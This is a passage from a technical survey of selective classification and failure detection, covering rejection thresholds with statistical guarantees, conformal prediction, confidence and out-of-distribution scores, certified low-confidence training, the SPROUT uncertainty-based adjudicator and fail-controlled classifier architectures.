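Geifman and El-Yaniv used such curves to compare two confidence scores on one ImageNet network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% with the largest class probability and more than 20% with a score based on repeated random dropout. Both scores came from the same network, so the difference was due to how they ranked the images. Comparing scores at a single point can mislead, though, because two curves may cross. Traub and colleagues argue that methods should be compared across all thresholds.

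Another reason for caution at the left-hand end is that few inputs remain there. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives 2·exp(−2nt²) as an upper bound on the chance that a measured selective risk is off by more than t, where n is the number of answered test inputs. With 1,000 answers, the chance of being off by more than 5 percentage points is at most about 1.3%. With 50 answers, the bound for the same error exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

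### Can the error rate be zero?

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked whether a classifier could be guaranteed both never to err and to answer a minimum share of inputs. They assumed that labels contain no noise and that the true rule is one of a known set of candidate rules, or hypotheses. Their classifier answers only when every hypothesis that fits all the training data gives the same label.

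Suppose a machine fails above some unknown temperature. In the training data, it ran normally at 60 degrees and below and failed at 70 and above. Any cutoff between 60 and 70 fits the data, so the classifier answers "fine" up to 60 and "failure" from 70, and refuses to answer in between.

The strategy can't err because the true rule is among those that fit the data, so when they all agree, their shared answer is correct. No other strategy with the same certainty can answer more inputs. If two rules that fit the data disagree about an input, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

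With a finite number of hypotheses, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, but there is no general guarantee of any coverage when the number of hypotheses is infinite. For example, suppose all inputs lie on a circle, the hypotheses are straight lines that separate two classes, and every training example is positive. A line can always separate one new point from all the old ones, so the hypotheses disagree about every new point and the classifier has to reject them all. However, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a coverage guarantee for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. They also gave an efficient test, which adds a new input to the training data with each label in turn and rejects it if a line can separate the classes both times.

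In this setting Chow's rule would never reject, because without noise the most likely label always has a true probability of 1. All the rejections come from not knowing which hypothesis is right. A real classifier has to deal with both that ignorance and ambiguous inputs. The zero-error strategy isn't available for a neural network trained on imperfect labels, because the number of possible networks is practically unlimited and the true rule may not fit the training labels.

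### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The practical substitute is a small error rate that holds with high probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target such as 2% selective risk, and a permitted chance δ that the guarantee fails. They also need labeled examples that the training didn't use. Their procedure then searches for a threshold:

1. Sort the examples by score and try the middle score as the threshold.
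2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one. Each step halves the range, so 5,000 examples need only 13 steps.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for a fixed threshold and given that n examples were accepted, the number of errors among them follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the true selective risk. The upper bound follows from this. It is the error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is only δ.

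With no errors among n accepted examples, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.69%. Testing 13 thresholds gives 13 chances for a bound to be wrong, so the procedure divides δ by 13, which raises the bound to 0.94%.

This argument has a gap because the proof assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search chooses it using the labels. A cautious correction would divide δ by 5,000, the number of possible thresholds, and raise the bound to 1.5%. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a procedure for image classifiers, avoids the problem by fixing a list of candidate thresholds before it uses any calibration label. Its bounds hold for all candidates at once with 95% probability, so it can safely pick the one that accepts the most images.

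The method's best-known result, from 2017, was on ImageNet, where Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a top-5 error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability. Top-5 error counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five most likely. The network, a ResNet-50, answered 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. When only the single most likely class counted, it answered 26% of the images under the same 2% target. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since then, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

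The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score reduces coverage, and with a useless one there may be no threshold that meets the target. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate over a whole population. *ShiftGuard* states that its own version doesn't apply to individual images or to arbitrary distribution shift.

### Returning several labels

Instead of giving one label or none, a classifier can use conformal prediction to return a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In a common version, the developer takes 999 labeled calibration examples and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The developer then takes the 900th smallest of these numbers. If it is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network monitor gives "normal" a probability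 of 0.91 and "attack" 0.09, the set is {normal}. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the set is {normal, attack}.

The guarantee holds because the new example's number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and therefore falls within the first 900 at least 90% of the time. This requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source and draws without replacement from a fixed pool meet this condition, but a stream that drifts over time doesn't.

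With a hundred classes, a set of three labels can be useful because it rules out the other 97, but with two classes, a set of both is no more informative than a rejection. If the classifier answers only when the set holds one label, those answers may be right less than 90% of the time, even though 90% of all sets contain the correct label. Suppose half of all inputs get both labels and the other half get one. The sets with both labels are always right, so the misses, which make up 10% of all inputs, all fall in the other half, where one answer in five is wrong.

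Recent work calibrates the decision to reject an input. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide whether to answer and another to decide which labels to include, and looks for the smallest label sets that meet both a coverage and a risk requirement. *LEC* (2025) keeps single answers and sets a rejection threshold that limits the error rate among them. This is difficult because a stricter threshold doesn't always lower that error rate. It may remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles this by bounding how unstable the choice of threshold is.

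The guarantee in *LEC* holds on average over both calibration sets and new inputs, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that allows too many errors for as long as it is used. The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv is stricter because it is meant to hold for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

### The gap to a perfect order

None of these guarantees specifies how much coverage will remain, which depends on how well the scores order the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real classifiers fall short of a perfect order. At each coverage, their gap is how much higher accuracy on the answered inputs would be under a perfect order. The classifier in the four-way count is right on 90% of all inputs and answers 88% of them, so a perfect order would leave no errors among its answers.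 It is right on 97.7% of the inputs it answers, so the gap is 2.3 points. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the area between the perfect and actual accuracy curves.

They trace the gap to five sources:

- Noise in the data. Some inputs don't determine their label. If every answer has a 70% chance of being right and nothing in the input shows which ones are, no score can sort them.
- A classifier too weak for the task, which errs where the best possible rule would not.
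- Ranking error, where the score accepts riskier inputs in place of safer ones.
- Chance variation in a finite test set, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Practical imperfections, chiefly incomplete training and distribution shift.

Rabanser and Papernot present these as an error budget whose terms add up to an upper bound on the gap. The bound as printed fails, for example, for a two-class classifier that always answers "1" when the true chance of "1" is 20% for every input. At low coverage its gap is 80 points, but the noise term is 20 points and the weakness and ranking terms are zero under the printed formulas. The bound holds if weakness is instead defined as the errors beyond those of the best possible rule, as the verbal description suggests. But noise and weakness then add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so the ranking term counts some errors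 twice. The list is useful as a checklist of causes, but it can't be used to divide the gap into shares.

They tested the causes separately. On an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, the gap grew when they blurred the crescents into each other and when they used a simpler classifier. Accuracy at each coverage was lower on photographs whose labels people disagreed about more. The gap also grew as artificial image corruptions became more severe, and it was larger on images from Camelyon17's new hospital than on images from the familiar ones.

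They also tested whether better-calibrated probabilities help. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Calibration error is the average difference between the two. The table shows results for three networks on CIFAR-100, taken from an earlier account of the experiment in Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Each cell gives the area of the gap, then the calibration error.

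| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks, reduced the gap for all three. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of doubtful examples during training, also reduced the gap for all three, but by less. Both methods also change which answers the classifier gives, so part of the improvement may come from fewer errors rather than a better ranking of its answers.

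Recalibration helps so little because most methods preserve the order of the confidence scores. If a method turns scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the ranking is unchanged, so the classifier accepts the same inputs at any given coverage and its risk-coverage curve stays the same. Calibration does matter for Chow's rule, where the threshold is a fixed probability.

Temperature scaling can change the order of predictions when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. After the scores are divided by a temperature of 3, the top probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Other researchers have measured small improvements from this effect. Some kinds of recalibration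 make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all predictions within a range the same score, which removes the order among them.

The same pattern appeared in a small test on Gemma 3, a family of language models, where temperature scaling left the gap unchanged and an ensemble reduced it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the area of the gap fell from 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the drop to the larger model's capacity. The larger model made fewer errors, which explains the drop, but its scores didn't order the answers any better. Ordering the answers at random would leave an area of −α ln α, where α is the accuracy, which rose from 59.6% to 74.5%. The gap is 35% of that random value for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one.

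To test whether a confidence score could rank inputs better, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the main classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this network did little better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it did clearly better than the largest class probability, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, it had only a small advantage over the ensemble but a larger one over the other methods. So on the two harder data sets, an ordinary network's features contain information about its likely errors that its largest class probability doesn't capture.

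## What signals show that a prediction is probably wrong?

Besides the class probabilities, a check can use the classifier's internal features, the input itself or the predictions of other models. It should catch errors on familiar data, as when a classifier for cats and dogs labels a blurred cat "dog". It should also catch unfamiliar data, such as a photograph of an airplane, for which that classifier has no right label. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and a score that works well for one can be useless for the other.

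### Scores from the output

The cheapest scores need only the class probabilities p₁ to p_K:

- the largest probability, max p_k
- the margin, which is the largest probability minus the second largest
- the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share

Maximum probability, margin and entropy rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum. Their margins are 0 and 0.25, so the first prediction is riskier by margin. Their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits, so the second is riskier by entropy.

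Other scores use the raw scores f_k, because softmax discards their overall level. The simplest is the largest f_k. The energy score, log Σ exp(f_k), is a smooth version of this maximum.

All of these measure how hard it is to choose among the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are familiar. Output scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Pictures of striped textures, which were unfamiliar, got probabilities as confident as those of familiar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds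 that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Rounding can also erase the ranking among the most confident predictions. If one raw score is far enough ahead of the others, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this happened to 82% of one vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for error detection from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the network.

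### Distance and density

The layer before the raw scores turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. If these lie far from the features of all the training examples, the input may be unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance measures this as

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where e(x) is the input's feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The effect of Σ⁻¹ is to count a deviation more heavily in a feature that normally varies little. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance in the first feature and 16 in the second. A nearest-neighbor score is simpler and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example.

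Distance from the training data fails to flag a new input when the network has no feature that sets that input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The task did not require it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

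Irrelevant features can make useful ones less effective. Li, Lu and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most informative directions. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar data to find those directions, and the best ones for one data set worked less well on others. They also trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar data from those of unfamiliar data, and treated its remaining error as the lowest any feature-based method could reach. This claim is too strong because a nonlinear rule might separate them better.

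Reconstruction error is computed from the input itself, using an autoencoder, a network that squeezes the input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The error is the distance ‖x − A(x)‖ between the input x and its reconstruction A(x), and it should be large for inputs unlike the training data. But an autoencoder can rebuild complex images badly even when they are familiar, and the error can be small for an ambiguous input that the classifier gets wrong.

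A generative model goes further and estimates the probability density p(x) of familiar data, but a better estimate doesn't always make a better detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centered on 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data is the same at −2 and 2, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar, and ranking by this density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model centered far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie and reaches 0.921, the best possible. The best ranking uses the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. Li, Lu and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet features, where detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the familiar data worse.

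### Disagreement among models

Several models trained on the same task can give a second opinion. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two models both give (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, because both are unsure in the same way. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. Repeated random dropout produces several predictions from one network, which takes less compute than training several networks.

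Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and disagreement between them won't reveal it. Disagreement also tends to shrink on all inputs as the training set grows, even on those that remain unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues showed this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that represented its uncertainty as a spread of possible last layers. With more training data, the spread narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a single model.

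In theory, the disagreement term should work best on new classes and the average-entropy term on familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two using 50 dropout samples per input and found no such pattern under distribution shift.

### Activations and learned confidence

Some scores use activations from inside the network. GRAM multiplies the activations of pairs of channels in each layer and records the range of each product for each class in the training data. For a new input, it adds up how far the products fall outside the ranges for the predicted class. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing an energy score.

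How well these methods work depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture but different training. The particular pairing of score and classifier explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did separately. ReAct was at or near its best on the standard network, probably because its developers had tuned it to such networks, and it did worse on networks whose training changed the activation patterns. GRAM's performance varied less from network to network.

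The remaining approach is to learn the confidence score. ConfidNet, for example, adds a second network that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier gives a picture of a cat 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the second network's training target is 0.1. The target is therefore low on errors even when the classifier is confident. After training, the second network has to estimate this probability without being given the correct class, and it can only learn from the kinds of error in its training data.

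ConfidNet's performance varies by dataset. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, it did worse than the largest class probability on photographs from wildlife cameras, where its average selective risk over all coverages (AURC) was 14.3% against 6.2%. It did better on tissue from Camelyon17's familiar hospitals, with 0.5% against 1.0%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than a dropout baseline, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and gave a slightly lower selective risk overall.

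### Training for low confidence

Instead of looking for a better score, a developer can train the classifier to be unsure away from its data. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, the outliers, that belong to none of the classes. The training loss is then

average of −log p_y(x) over familiar images + κ · average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(z) over outliers

where y is the correct class and κ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, an even spread costs 2.30, while 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others costs 4.15.

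This lowers confidence at the outliers themselves but guarantees nothing just beside them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show a picture of a chimpanzee on which a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure is suitably unsure. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale made it overconfident again. Their own method, GOOD, trains on an upper bound that covers every such change:

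1. Replace each pixel value by an interval, from x − 0.01 to x + 0.01.
2. Pass the intervals through the network. For a weighted sum, the upper end uses the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights. If a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − 3b lies between −1 and 0.
3. At the last layer, bound the lead of every class over every other class. These bounds give a ceiling on the largest probability.
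4. Adjust the weights to lower the ceiling on outliers while keeping the familiar images correctly labeled.

The ceiling on confidence for the chimpanzee image was 22.7%, and the lowest possible confidence was 10%. The training outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, and forcing low confidence around those would have lowered confidence on familiar images too. This version therefore applied the worst-case term only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds.

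Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. A year later, the same three researchers gave a less favorable assessment in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021). They put GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91% and add that the method doesn't scale to ImageNet. The main reason for the lower accuracy is the architecture. Intervals widen from layer to layer, so the bounds are useful only in fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate to begin with.

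Their replacement, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and puts the guarantee in a separate small network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that the input is familiar. The final probability of class k is

q(x) · p_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Combining the two networks can't change a label, because every class gets the same multiplier and the same added constant. Since p_k is never above 1, the final confidence is at most q + (1 − q)/K. With ten classes, if the interval bounds show that q stays below 0.1 around an unfamiliar image, no class probability there can exceed 0.19, whatever the classifier outputs. A constraint on the discriminator's last layer also makes confidence fall far from the data, where the ReLU theorem predicts certainty for ordinary networks.

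Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or of ordinary detection performance, but their method lowers confidence on familiar data. If q is 0.6 for a familiar image and the classifier gives its class 0.99, the final probability is 0.63. Shifting one parameter can raise q, but this weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, so it doesn't ensure a low upper limit on confidence for a new kind of input. Meinke and colleagues deliberately exclude manipulated versions of familiar images from the guarantee.

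Outlier exposure may do more harm when familiar classes look different. Li, Lu and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure improved its detection of most sets of new classes. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images whose labels hadn't changed, and also fell on ordinary test images. Meinke and colleagues classify outlier exposure as a method that keeps accuracy high, but they used a much larger outlier collection, so the choice of outliers may explain part of the difference.

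The choice of examples for the "unfamiliar" class also affects which inputs a classifier can detect as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unfamiliar" class. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Good at one task, poor at the other

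Krumpl and colleagues measured both tasks on the same 56 classifiers. The table gives AUROC in percent for three of their scores, summarized over the classifiers. Results that involve unfamiliar images are also summarized over four kinds of such images.

| Score | Right vs. wrong answers, familiar images | Right answers vs. unfamiliar images | Wrong answers vs. unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
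| Largest class probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but is no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar ones. This makes sense because an image of a cat can produce normal activations even when it is misclassified.

Krumpl and colleagues criticize the largest class probability because it does not reliably separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This is a fault in a detector meant only to find unfamiliar data, but a fail-controlled classifier should reject both kinds of image, so the last column hardly matters for it. The largest class probability is the best of the three in the other two columns.

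The usual benchmark for unfamiliar data hides this because it gives a higher result to a score that accepts every familiar image, including the misclassified ones. The standard network misclassifies about a quarter of familiar images. With that mix, the largest class probability has an overall AUROC of roughly 85, below 88 for nearest-neighbor distance and 90 for GRAM. Jaeger and colleagues had objected to this kind of scoring and proposed measuring how many wrong answers are accepted.

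Results from Jaeger and colleagues also show this conflict, but in the opposite direction. The next table compares two scores on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 by their average selective risk over all coverages. For the last three rows, they left out misclassified familiar images to isolate the effect of the new classes.

| Test images | Largest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
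|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known categories, new members | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance helps a little on two of the three sets of new classes but more than doubles the risk on new members of known categories. Across all the data sets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines (the largest class probability, with or without dropout) over the whole range of failures. These comparisons used AURC, which Traub and colleagues later criticized for overweighting confident errors, so small differences are weak evidence. But *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), reviewing earlier evaluations, also finds that elaborate scores rarely catch errors better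 than simple ones. It cites a benchmark on medical images in which no single score was best in every setting.

If one score can't judge both familiarity and correctness well, a check can use a separate score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. They tested mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. For a CIFAR-100 network tested with unfamiliar images very different from the familiar ones, the average selective risk was 36.8% with the largest class probability alone, 54.9% with GRAM alone, and 31.3% with both. A score that is poor by itself can therefore still add information the other lacks. When the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, adding GRAM lowered the risk only from 20.3% to 20.1%.

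These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, chosen on the test data. A pair chosen this way can't do worse than a single score. In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues set the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested on handwritten digits. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of familiar inputs that get a correct answer. Using both scores together gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.9 and 24.4 for each score alone. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the pair would have reached 31.9. Setting the thresholds without knowing what the unfamiliar data would be therefore lost most of the possible gain from using two scores.

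### SPROUT: nine measures and an adjudicator

SPROUT, the safety monitor that Khokhar and colleagues presented in 2026, computes up to nine measures of uncertainty and feeds them to an adjudicator, a second classifier that decides whether to reject the main classifier's prediction. SPROUT needs only the main classifier's labels and probabilities, not access to its internals.

The adjudicator has three versions, one for tabular classifiers that learned from labeled examples (supervised), one for tabular classifiers that learned without labels and flag unusual rows (unsupervised), and one for image classifiers. The table shows each measure's importance in each version, which reflects how much the version's decision trees relied on it. Each column adds up to about 1, and a dash means that the version doesn't use the measure.

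| Measure | Supervised, tabular | Unsupervised, tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features outside their usual range | 0.032 | 0.054 | – |
| 1 minus the largest class probability | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.181 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| Entropy of a separate naive Bayes classifier | 0.010 | – | – |
| Agreement with one checking classifier | 0.189 | – | 0.107 |
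| Average agreement with several checkers | 0.394 | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| Agreement with copies of one checker trained on different samples | 0.289 | 0.186 | – |
| Share of nearest training examples with the same predicted label | 0.004 | 0.034 | – |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.017 | 0.122 | 0.086 |

The agreement measures run from −1 to 1. The sign is positive if the checker gives the same label as the main classifier and negative if it doesn't, and the size reflects how certain the checker is. The printed formula uses the checker's entropy as the size, but entropy is highest when the checker is least certain, so the formula fits this description only if the scale is reversed. The range check is crude because, as printed, it allows 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the average, so about 37% of normally distributed values fall outside the range even on familiar data.

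Khokhar and colleagues trained and tested the adjudicators on predictions from 35 data sets. Four contained images, and the other 31 were tabular, covering network attacks, forged biometric readings, hardware failures and connected devices. For the supervised version, they ran nine classifiers on 26 of the tabular data sets and recorded the measures for more than 13 million predictions and whether each was wrong. A random forest of 30 decision trees then learned to predict the errors. They tested it on the remaining five tabular data sets and repeated the procedure with five different splits. They trained the image adjudicator on three data sets at a time and tested it on the fourth.

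The adjudicator takes only the measures as input, so it can be used on a new task without retraining. The checkers and the autoencoder must be retrained on data from the new task. The tests also cover only the first of the two jobs, because each main classifier's test data came from the same source as its training data, even though the data sets were new to the adjudicator.

Errors fell sharply in some tests. On a ten-class version of Food-101, a set of food photographs, AlexNet's error rate fell by 80%, from 16.7% to 3.3%. On SDN20, a network attack dataset, logistic regression misclassified 22.63% of inputs. With SPROUT, it made no errors and rejected 22.64% of inputs, so only about one input in 10,000 was rejected when the classifier had been correct.

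The SDN20 result does not independently confirm earlier work. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) had already reported the same three rates and, for the supervised version, identical importances for every measure. That paper trained its adjudicator on a different selection of data sets, so the later paper probably carried these numbers over.

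SPROUT removed only a small share of the errors on Flower (flower photographs) and FER2013 (facial expressions). On UNSW-NB15, another set of network attacks, the 2023 version halved a decision tree's errors but lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 80.2%. Only 60% of the predictions it rejected there were wrong, but that is four times the share expected from random rejection. The unsupervised version at least halved the error rate but left many errors on sensor data from a power plant. Its checkers also learn without labels, which makes them less reliable. Classification took about four times as long with the supervised tabular version and about five times as long with the other two.

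### Would a better classifier have done as well?

In SPROUT's supervised tabular version, the three measures of agreement with other classifiers account for 87% of the total importance, compared with 59% for images. These shares suggest that SPROUT relies mostly on agreement with other classifiers, but they don't show the effect of removing any one measure, because related measures can replace each other.

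On tabular data, the checkers include random forests and XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence and that Khokhar and colleagues call notoriously good. These check logistic regression, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes. AlexNet dates from 2012, and its five checkers are all later designs. In both headline results, then, stronger classifiers were probably checking a weaker one, which raises the question of why the system shouldn't just use the checkers' answers.

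A simple rule is to answer only when a checker and logistic regression agree. Suppose the checker is wrong on 100 of 10,000 SDN20 inputs, an error rate invented for illustration. Logistic regression gives the same wrong label on 40 of those 100 inputs and the right label on the other 60.

| System | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 7,737 | 2,263 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, if the checker agrees | 7,677 | 40 | 2,283 |
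| Checker alone | 9,900 | 100 | 0 |

The combination looks excellent compared with logistic regression alone. It makes 60 fewer errors than the checker but also gives 2,223 fewer correct answers. Under the rule for weighing rejections against errors, it beats the checker only if a rejection is less than about 1/38 as bad as an error. The checker might avoid those 60 errors with far fewer rejections by rejecting its own least confident predictions.

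The real SDN20 results support this. SPROUT rejected all of logistic regression's errors and almost none of its correct answers, so its measures must have contained nearly all the information needed to tell when the label was wrong. If that information came mainly from the checkers, as the importances suggest, the checkers probably had the right label for most of the rejected inputs. But because SDN20 has six classes, a checker could also have disagreed with logistic regression and been wrong itself.

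Khokhar and colleagues compare each classifier with and without SPROUT. A fairer test would give the strongest checker its own rejection threshold and compare it with the SPROUT-equipped classifier at the same residual error, counting how many inputs each system answers and how long each takes. SPROUT could still be the better choice where the main classifier can't be replaced, for instance because a supplier delivers it as a sealed product or a regulator has approved only that one. The case for SPROUT would also be stronger if it caught many errors of the best available classifier, since no checker would then be stronger than the classifier it checks.

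## How can checks and classifiers be combined so that the whole can reject?

SPROUT surrounds one classifier with checks, one of several possible arrangements. Khokhar and colleagues describe nine in their 2025 paper. Five add checks to a single classifier, and four combine several fail-controlled classifiers, called members, into a larger one. Most of the nine adapt designs that engineers already used for unreliable hardware and software.

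### Checks around one classifier

A self-checking classifier computes a trust score as part of its normal work. For example, a classifier that decides by comparing a number with a cutoff can use the distance from the cutoff as its score and reject predictions that fall too close. This takes almost no extra time, but it misses any error that lies far from the cutoff. Standard software libraries don't offer such scores for most classifiers, so developers must build their own. The idea of self-checking comes from hardware in which duplicate units do the same job and a difference between their outputs signals a fault.

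A watchdog timer runs alongside the classifier and measures how long it takes to answer. The system rejects an answer that arrives suspiciously early, and a late answer counts as a rejection because nothing came when it was due. Engineers first used watchdog timers on electronic and mechanical equipment. The timers add negligible time and work with any classifier, but they mainly detect trouble in the hardware, the operating system or other software. Many neural networks do the same arithmetic for every input, so a wrong label takes as long as a right one. The time limits also need retuning whenever the hardware changes.

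An input check runs before the classifier. If it finds the input anomalous, corrupted or manipulated, it rejects the input and the classifier doesn't need to run. Every other input has to go through both, which takes longer than running the classifier alone. The check can't catch the classifier's errors on inputs that look ordinary, and it rejects some damaged inputs that the classifier could have classified correctly. In one variant, an autoencoder measures the damage and also passes a cleaned-up image to the classifier.

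An output check runs last and compares the largest class probability, or the entropy, with a threshold. It adds almost no computation, but it misses every confident error. The same threshold can also affect classifiers very differently. The decision trees in the experiments always gave their chosen class a probability of 1, so a threshold of 0.8 never rejected anything. In 2024, Zoppi and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each classifier, set to reject about 15% of predictions on validation data.

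A safety wrapper can act before, during and after classification. The SPROUT wrapper works from outside the classifier, which makes it slow. A wrapper with access to the internals can check a network's activations while the classifier is running. That adds little time, but developers have to design and tune the wrapper for that one classifier. The wrappers that Khokhar and colleagues tested are simpler and reject an input if either an input check or an output check fails. Such a wrapper never lets through more errors than either check alone, but it also rejects at least as many correct answers. It misses an error when the input looks familiar and the classifier is confident.

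### Several members

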